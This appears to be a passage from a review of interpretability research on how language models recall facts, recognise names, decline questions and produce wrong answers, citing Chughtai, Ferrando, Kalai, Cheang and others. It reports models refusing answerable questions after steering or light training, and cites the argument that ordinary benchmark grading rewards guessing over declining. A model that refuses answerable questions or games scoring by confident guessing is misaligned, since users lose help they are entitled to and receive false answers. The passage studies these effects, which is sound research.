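Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less exact process than the three-step account, which suggests that the model uses the relation to select one attribute from the subject's vector. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Because the residual stream is a running sum, they could estimate how much each component adds to the score of each possible next word. They could also divide an attention head's contribution between the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens.

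Some heads read mainly from the subject and raise the scores of words linked with it. Others read mainly from the relation and raise the scores of many words of the right type, such as the names of countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position also raise the scores of words of the right type. Most of these components could not produce the correct answer alone, but they all raise its score.

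The subject heads are not very selective. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". The model's ranking for "The Colosseum is in the country of" shows the effects of both kinds of head. Italy comes first, followed by Albania, a country with no obvious link to the Colosseum, and then Rome, which is linked to the Colosseum but isn't a country.

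The following scores are invented to show how the addition works. For simplicity, they assume that the model can choose only among four words.

| Word | Score from the subject | Score from the relation | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 4 | 3 | 7 | 85.3% |
| Rome | 5 | 0 | 5 | 11.5% |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.6% |
| gladiators | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.6% |

The subject alone would select Rome, and the relation alone would leave Italy and Spain tied. Only the total puts Italy first. To get the probabilities, the model raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides each result by their sum. Italy's two-point lead over Rome therefore makes it about seven times as likely.

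Now suppose the Colosseum is more strongly associated with Rome, so the subject gives Rome a score of 8 instead of 5. Rome's total rises to 8 and its probability to 72.4%, while Italy's probability falls to 26.6%. The model now gives a wrong answer with high probability, although its scores for Italy haven't changed. A weaker relation can have a similar effect. If the relation in the original table added only 1 point to each country, Italy and Rome would tie at 5. "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace could be an error of this kind, in which a strong association with the subject outweighs what the relation adds.

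Chughtai and colleagues show that these contributions exist, but they did not measure how much each type matters overall. They acknowledge that the boundaries between types of head are somewhat arbitrary. They chose prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer in its top ten. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### The relation takes effect before the entity

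The workshop paper *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured when each part of the question starts to control the answer, by taking the vector at the end of one prompt and inserting it at the same position and layer of another. Suppose the second prompt asks for the capital of France. A vector from a prompt about the language of France should change the answer to "French" if it carries the relation. A vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan should change the answer to "Tokyo" if it carries the entity.

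Agarwal tested every other layer. The table shows where the success rate first passed 40% and stayed above it at the next tested layer.

| Model | Number of layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | Layer 6 | Layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

The gap in the table is 10 to 16 layers. With thresholds from 20% to 50%, it ranged from 4 to 20 layers, but the relation always came first. Agarwal also inserted vectors from prompts that differed in both entity and relation, such as one about the language of Japan. Inserting them in the middle layers tended to make the prompt about the capital of France produce "French", which combines the new relation with the old entity. Inserting them in late layers tended to make it produce "Japanese".

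Information about the entity is present much earlier, but at the entity's own token. Swapping the vectors there in early layers changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, compared with about 2.4% for swaps at the last position. This is unsurprising, because changing a token's vector near the start of the model is almost the same as changing the word. More informatively, the pattern reversed in late layers, where swaps at the entity's token succeeded in only 2% to 4% of cases and swaps at the last position in 88% to 97%. So for much of the computation, the last position carries the type of answer required but not yet the entity it concerns. If information about the entity then arrived only weakly, the model might choose a common answer of the right type.

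These results fit the order that Geva and colleagues found and extend it to newer models. However, only two of Agarwal's eight groups of prompts, those about capitals and languages, concern facts about named places. The other six cover topics such as past tenses, plurals and chemical symbols.

### Facts that change over time

For some relations, the answer depends on the date as well as the subject. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They kept only pairs of subject and relation for which the model gave correct answers that differed between at least two years.

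The year affects the answer by two routes. In one, information about the year reaches the subject's tokens in the early and middle layers. Niwa and colleagues took the vector at the end of the name from a prompt with one year and inserted it into the same prompt with a different year. This raised the score of the first year's answer and lowered that of the second year's, while answers from other years hardly changed. For Ronaldo, this corresponds to inserting the vector from 2010 into a prompt about 2020, which would raise the score of Real Madrid and lower that of Juventus. A general adjustment for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The vector therefore seems to represent something like "Ronaldo in 2010", and not just Ronaldo plus a separate date.

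On the other route, the last position reads the year directly, and MLP layers there use it to score the right answer higher. Transferring only this signal from one prompt to the other recovered 37% to 49% of the difference in scores between the two answers. Almost none of the difference was recovered when the researchers kept the MLP outputs fixed.

The routes work largely in parallel. Niwa and colleagues measured the gain from allowing only one route at a time. In three models, the two gains added up to within 5% of the gain from both routes together, and in the fourth they fell 7% short. Most questions benefited from both routes, but each route's share depended on the relation. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for positions that people held, and 20% to 46% for sports teams.

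Niwa and colleagues also found that changing the relation had a much larger effect than changing the year on which attention heads read from the name. When they removed what the most relation-sensitive tenth of the heads read from the name, the model's top prediction changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for similar heads chosen at random. In the invented example, the scores from the subject would therefore also depend on the question, so the contributions that are added together aren't fully independent.

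All the prompts put the year before the name. If the year came after, the name's vector could not include it. Niwa and colleagues did not test that order in English because it would have required unusual sentences.

### Several paths to the same fact

Enrichment spans several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested how many of these layers a fact needs, using 2,000 correctly answered prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

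They first froze the vectors at the entity's tokens after a given layer and found the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then searched for layers the model could skip. At the skipped layers, they replaced the vectors for Merkel with vectors from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so those layers could not contribute anything about Merkel. The search ended with a path, meaning a set of layers that together were enough to produce the answer and none of which the model could skip.

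| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path, including the starting vector | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The researchers found the second path by letting the search continue into deeper layers. These second paths were much sparser, with average gaps of 6.5 layers in LLaMA and 10.4 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the first path to the end of the second produced another path that worked. The search did not try every combination of layers, so it may have missed many more.

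The alternative paths show that different layers can do the same job, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model uses these deeper paths when nobody intervenes. The location of the paths depends on the method. Without the vectors from the other entity, LLaMA's second paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The number of steps changed much less, so the evidence that recall takes several steps is stronger than the evidence for the exact location of any alternative path.

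### The dispute over where facts are stored

Meng and colleagues treated the success of ROME as evidence that causal tracing had located facts correctly. If that reasoning is right, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing locates each fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J by comparing the tracing effect at a layer with how much a ROME edit there raised the probability of the new answer.

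At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually change, yet edits within that range worked well.

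Part of the reason may be that nearly every edit worked. The average score was 99% of the maximum at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But this also undermines the use of successful edits as evidence of where a fact was stored. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold the new fact, and the old one may have been stored elsewhere.

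Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets. Tracing and editing results were more closely related when they redesigned the edit to resemble causal tracing, training the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted editing success much better than the tracing results did.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit may work by changing a step that recall has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. Chughtai and colleagues cite Thibodeau's 2022 suggestion that ROME inserts a "loud" fact. The edit would raise the score of "Paris" above that of "Seattle" without removing the old association between the Space Needle and Seattle. Both explanations fit the finding that edits work in many places.

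The location may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen-type models rely more on attention. Yet the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are MLP neurons in early layers. Both findings could be correct if MLP neurons identify the entity and attention supplies more of its attributes, but neither study tested this.

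Researchers know roughly which layers matter, but they are still far from knowing how those layers compute an attribute. Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer factual recall neuron by neuron in 2023. Three years later, Hochman and colleagues still describe the precise mechanics of retrieval as unclear.

### Are facts filed under entities?

The claim that models file facts under entities is best supported as a description of how models access facts. Results from tracing, blocking and swapping vectors all suggest that the end of the subject's name is a place where the model gathers information about the entity. Changing the vector there can change the answer, and the changes can be specific to that entity, as in the experiments with dates. These effects appear in several model families, but mostly in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and in short prompts that the models answer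 correctly.

The enriched vector at the end of the first path was often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues inserted it into the later layers but removed the entity's information from the earlier ones, LLaMA failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. The last position apparently needs some of the intermediate vectors as well, so the evidence does not support the idea of a complete record stored in one place.

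It is also uncertain whether a model always identifies the entity before it retrieves a fact. Hochman and colleagues inserted vectors from each path into a separate prompt designed to make the model write the entity's name. For names of several tokens, they could recover the full name from only 12.9% of the first paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. This test can miss an identity that the model represents in some other form, and the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B show that an early signal for an entity can be enough to retrieve its facts. Still, a model may begin to assemble an attribute from parts of a name without first forming a representation from which the whole name can be recovered.

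## How a model decides whether it knows a name

Most research on recall uses facts that the model can produce. But people also ask about entities that a model has learned nothing about, and the model may then decline to give an answer or make one up. Several studies have found internal signals that reflect whether a name is familiar, and in some models, changing these signals affects whether the model declines.

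Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, fairly simple neural network that researchers train on vectors from inside a language model. It learns a long list of directions and approximates each vector $x$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction in the list, $a_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is the same for every vector. For any one vector, most weights are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, and work out what it represents from the texts in which its weight is above zero. For example, Anthropic found features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model for San Francisco and for the chemist Rosalind Franklin. Features like these respond to the entity's name in many languages and to pictures of it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that the list of features may be incomplete, so a model may represent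 something that the autoencoder has no feature for.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. They acknowledge that some labels will be wrong, because a model can guess an attribute or know only facts they did not ask about.

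They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for known names is the share of known names on which it is active minus the share of unknown names:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that was active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. The score for unknown names reverses the subtraction. To find a feature that works for every type of entity, the researchers chose the one whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They excluded features that were often active on ordinary text.

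The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B were mostly in layers 0 to 5. This would fit a model that identifies an entity before it detects whether the entity is familiar, but the two results come from different models.

Gemma's known-name feature is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and its unknown-name feature is active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name feature is also active on "Michael Joordan", so a misspelling may be enough to make the model classify a famous person's name as unknown.

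Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features only track how predictable a name is, since famous names are also easier to predict token by token. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation (at most 0.07) between the features' activity and the probability of the token. They also tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Model | Known-name feature active | Unknown-name feature active |
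|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but nearly half of the new titles did not activate the unknown-name feature in either Gemma model. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training text for other reasons.

### Strengthening and removing the features

To test whether the features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They strengthened a feature by adding its direction to the residual stream at the end of the name and at the tokens that follow the question. Strengthening the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of entity. It also made the model refuse to answer a question about a well-known basketball player.

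The added vector was about twice as large as the vector it was added to, and an addition that large could disrupt the model in other ways. One published series shows Gemma's answers about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. Without the added vector, Gemma answered Berlin. At strengths of 200 to 400 it declined to answer, but at 500, which is within the range used in the experiments, it called him a professional soccer player. At some higher strengths it changed his surname.

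Removing the unknown-name feature is a useful second test because it adds nothing to the model. The researchers changed the weights so that no component could write in the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. Both results suggest that this direction contributes to refusals in Gemma 2 2B.

Strengthening the known-name feature had a much smaller effect, reducing refusals only slightly. In one example, Gemma declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but invented an answer after the researchers strengthened this feature.

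The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which had only learned to predict text, yet their features also influenced refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues take this to mean that chat training used a signal the model already had. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training examples meant to reduce hallucinations by encouraging the model to refuse.

The features also affect the attention heads that extract attributes. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, a head in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B raises the scores of "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers". This head and another in layer 18 attend more to the end of a name when the entity is known. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that attention even for known entities, and strengthening the known-name feature increased it for unknown ones. A false signal that a name is unfamiliar could therefore stop the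 model from retrieving facts it has stored, as well as make it more likely to refuse.

The results were less consistent in larger models. Ferrando and colleagues compared each model's top features with ten random ones and counted how often the top feature changed attention significantly more in the expected direction.

| Model | Known-name feature raises attention | Unknown-name feature lowers attention |
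|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-ranked unknown-name feature passed 9 of the 10 comparisons, so the procedure may have picked the wrong feature there. The effects on refusal were weaker in both larger models, and strengthening the known-name feature in Llama did not reduce refusals.

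### A default towards declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a stand-in for the model's MLP layers that uses 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. They traced how these features influenced one another on particular prompts, then tested their explanations by changing activations in Claude itself.

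Claude completed the bare sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model leans towards declining before it has processed the name. A second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens this tendency and also seems to be active by default whenever a name appears.

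Features specific to Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model then answers "Basketball". In this account, the model declines by default unless it is overridden by a familiar name, so it does not need to detect that Batkin is unknown.

Interventions partly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" in place of the sport. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have any interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying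 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successful ones.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

A check on whether a name is familiar can't show whether the model knows the particular fact it was asked for. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the Anthropic study.

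Some of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. This supports their explanation that Karpathy's familiar name had switched off the default, and that Claude then gave a plausible title. The result does not show whether Claude had no paper of his stored or had one and failed to recall it.

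A model may recognise a name but know nothing about it, or fail to recognise a name it has stored facts about. If the model declines to answer unless it recognises the name, and can recall whatever it has stored, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The model has the fact | The model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises the name | Correct answer | Invented answer |
| It does not recognise the name | Unnecessary refusal | Appropriate refusal |

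The evidence for unnecessary refusals comes mainly from interventions, such as the one that made Gemma refuse a question about a famous player. These refusals could also occur without intervention when a question uses an unfamiliar alias or a misspelling, and the pairs of names in RedirectQA could help test this.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between recognising a name and knowing facts about it. Brzezinka asked four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family, who or what various athletes, cities, writers and musicians are. Each category had 42 famous entities, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. A linear probe separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly in every model, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Brzezinka then had each model describe each athlete in one sentence five times, and another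 language model graded the answers about the 42 famous athletes.

| Model | Athletes with five correct answers, strict grading | Athletes counted as correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
| Bielik 7B | 10 | 24 |
| Bielik 11B | 19 | 33 |

The strict grading exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it could mark an answer wrong for being cut off at the length limit. Even under lenient grading, the smallest model was reliable on only six athletes, although its internal activity distinguished famous names from invented ones. Larger models recalled more facts, but recognition was already near its maximum in the smallest model.

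Across 2,520 responses about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models refused only twice and hedged once. They carried a signal that many of the names were unfamiliar, but it had almost no effect on whether they answered. A probe can detect information in the activations even if the model never uses it to decide whether to answer.

A better safeguard would depend on the whole question, not just the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma chat models, using only questions that the models had tried to answer. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, one feature just before the answer distinguished correct answers from errors with a score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This is well above chance but too low to identify individual errors reliably. The same feature is also active on text about things that are undisclosed or unexplained, such as a fire whose cause is still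 under investigation.

### False recognition in newer models

A model can also treat an unfamiliar name as a familiar one. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested this by asking models whether they knew of particular public figures, and mixing in invented names. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of the invented names. A few of these claims may be justified, because an invented name can match a real person's. The test also relies on the models' own reports, so it does not show whether features like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku cause the false recognition.

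*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some tested models often refused to describe little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography.

Not all models decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Of the 296 questions about earlier events, it got 156 wrong and declined none. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards. The model's refusals seem to depend more on a recent date in the question than on whether it knows the answer.

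Kazei found a feature in Qwen that corresponds to the opening words of a refusal, but none that marks an invented answer. He concludes that Qwen answers by default, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma and Claude. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's vectors, so it could have missed a relevant feature.

He also pushed the model towards refusing on 30 questions that it had answered wrongly. At the highest strength, all 30 responses began like a refusal, with phrases such as "As of", but only 30% ended as one, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. In this model, the intervention mainly controls how a response begins. Ferrando and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, so their counts could include responses that began with an apology and then gave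 an answer.

Kazei repeated the intervention on Gemma 2 2B, where a strong push turned 87% of wrong answers into complete refusals. Pushes smaller than the model's own vectors did so for 30% to 40%, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. This supports the earlier finding that a direction in Gemma affects refusal, though Kazei used a different direction and questions that were not chosen to test familiarity with names. No one appears to have published a search for known-name features inside the leading commercial models of 2026, so what determines whether those models answer is unknown.

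### Why training can reward a guess

Differences in training may explain why some models decline so rarely. In the first stage of training, the text after "was born on" is nearly always a date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors arise at this stage even if the training text contains no mistakes. Birthdays follow no pattern from which a model could infer a missing one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

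Later training could teach the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, while declining always scores zero. Optimising a model for such scores therefore encourages guessing, even when the guess is very unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining, while the other may give partial credit.

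They propose a penalty for errors that depends on a stated confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer still earns one point and declining earns zero, but a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of a guess becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which does not match its own formula.)

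Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions and each has memorised 60 of the answers. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that declines | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that guesses | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Under ordinary grading, the model that guesses comes out ahead despite its 36 false answers. With the penalty, those answers cost it 108 points.

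The mathematics shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but not how much this has influenced any particular model, because Kalai and colleagues examined published benchmarks and developers can use different rewards in training. Kazei's comparison of models provides some evidence that training matters. Among questions about recent events that the models failed to answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5%, while Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third. Llama 3's training included a stage that produced refusals for questions the model had answered confidently and wrongly, and Kazei found no similar stage in the reports on Qwen3. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that stage.

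A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a familiar name leads a model to give a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right, the model will still answer when the threshold for answering is 75%.

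## Wrong facts about well-known entities

A familiar name can lead a model to answer a question, but the answer may still be wrong. Cheang and colleagues argue that models make such errors in two different ways. A model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston might say that she was born in Portland, because Portland is a plausible city. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using something it did learn, since the two names often appear together. The same association would correctly answer the question of where Obama taught law. (The paper's own example of a correct use, that Obama studied in Chicago, is mistaken.)

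Cheang and colleagues call errors like Obama's Chicago "associated hallucinations" and errors like Johnston's Portland "unassociated hallucinations". Associated hallucinations matter more here because the model finds the right entity but still gives a wrong fact about it.

### Testing whether an error depends on the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B with 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They chose these relations because each question has one answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. For each wrong answer, they ran the model again while blocking attention from the subject's tokens, then measured how much its predictions changed. If the model was relying on the name, the change should be large.

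They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the original set of probabilities for the next token, $Q$ is the set after blocking, and $M$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when blocking changes nothing and 1 when the two sets of predictions have no token in common. Suppose a model can choose only between Chicago and Boston. If blocking Obama's name lowers the probability of Chicago from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.28. If the probability falls only to 0.7, the divergence is about 0.01.

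The researchers set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They labelled an error "associated" if its divergence was above this average and "unassociated" otherwise.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. These shares depend heavily on the threshold. Many correct answers must fall below the average for correct answers, so some "unassociated" errors may rely on the subject as much as ordinary correct answers do.

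A large divergence also doesn't show what information the model used from the name. A model asked for someone's father could invent a man with the same surname, and blocking the name would then change its prediction a lot. But if such guesses explained most associated errors, those errors should be as common for obscure people as for famous ones.

### Famous and obscure subjects

They are far more common for famous people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table gives LLaMA's results for the least and most popular groups.

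| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors | Associated share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% | 29% |

LLaMA made about half as many errors on the most popular subjects as on the least popular ones, which agrees with earlier evidence that models are more accurate about well-known entities. Associated errors made up a larger share of its errors on the most popular subjects than on the least popular ones. But even for the most popular subjects, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones, so a wrong answer about a famous person doesn't necessarily result from a strong association.

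### Is the labelling circular?

The researchers sorted the errors by the effect of blocking attention, so that effect can't also confirm that the two types differ. In a further check, they corrupted the vectors at the name or at the last position, which affected associated errors about as much as correct answers, and unassociated errors much less. This check isn't fully independent of the sorting, because the vectors at the name influence the answer largely through the attention that the researchers had blocked.

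Their measurements of the name's own vector are better evidence, since they don't depend on how far the information travels afterwards. On average, this vector was about as long for associated errors as for correct answers, but for unassociated errors it was shorter in nearly all layers, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. The difference is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if the model had learned less about those subjects. Page views, which come from outside the model, separate the two types of error much more clearly.

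At the last position, the vectors for different questions start out similar and diverge as information about each subject arrives. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) had fallen to about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. It was still about 0.5 for unassociated errors, which suggests that those vectors mostly reflect the questions' shared wording.

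The evidence therefore supports the claim that associated errors and correct answers pass through similar stages, in line with the three-step account of recall. It does not show that the computations are identical, because Cheang and colleagues compared the strength and general shape of the signals, not the particular attributes that the model retrieved.

### Detecting each type of error

If associated errors and correct answers produce similar internal states in the model, a detector that reads those states should have trouble telling them apart. To test this, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two simpler signals, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject.

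They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half. Suppose two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.2. The error has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every error above every correct answer has an AUROC of 1.

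| Signal in LLaMA-3-8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal was much worse at detecting associated errors, and probability and popularity were no better than guessing. Probability's poor result makes sense if a strong association concentrates the model's predictions on a few names, whether or not the right one is among them. When the model has little information about the subject, it spreads its predictions over many names, and the low probability of any one answer reveals the error.

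An AUROC of 0.69 is not much use in practice. At one setting, the probe on the last position caught 60% of associated errors but flagged 32% of correct answers. If those rates held for LLaMA's most popular subjects, for every 100 questions the probe would catch about 8 of the 14 associated errors and wrongly flag about 17 of the 52 correct answers.

Training a model to decline ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to keep 1,000 correct answers and to replace 1,000 errors of one type with refusals. They then counted how often it refused to answer new questions.

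| Errors used in training | Refusals on associated errors | Refusals on unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Associated | 33% | 23.5% |
| Unassociated | 28% | 82% |

The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It was therefore about as likely to refuse when it had been right as when it had made an associated error, as one would expect if it could not distinguish the two. The training was fairly light, with a single pass over the examples and a small set of added weights. More training might improve these figures, but it would also have to avoid making the model refuse more questions it could answer.

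### Associations from words that appear together

Cheang and colleagues show that some wrong answers depend on the subject, but they didn't search the training text for the cause. One likely cause is co-occurrence, meaning how often two names appear in the same text. Kang and Choi studied this in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2023), using GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models, whose training text is public. For each subject in LAMA, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and each possible answer.

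Several of GPT-J's errors fit the idea well:

| Prompt | Correct answer (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

The Bell Labs error occurred even though the correct answer is not rare. More than 1,700 documents mention Bell Labs and Nokia together, but three times as many mention Bell Labs and Google. In Kang and Choi's presentation of the work, a hypothetical model makes the same kind of mistake by naming Hillary as Barack Obama's wife.

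A minority of GPT-J's errors, 38%, were words that appear with the subject more often than the correct answer does. The share was 15% when the correct answer ranked around second by how often it appears with the subject, and 95% when it ranked lowest. Some of this rise is automatic, because the lower the correct answer ranks, the more words there are that appear with the subject more often.

Co-occurrence is often a good guide to the truth, which may be why models learn to depend on it. Kang and Choi restricted the candidates to words that are correct answers to some question about the same relation. Choosing the candidate that appeared with the subject in the most documents then gave the right answer for about 60% of facts. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did no better under the same restriction. Counting documents gives the wrong answer when an incorrect candidate appears with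 the subject more often than the correct one.

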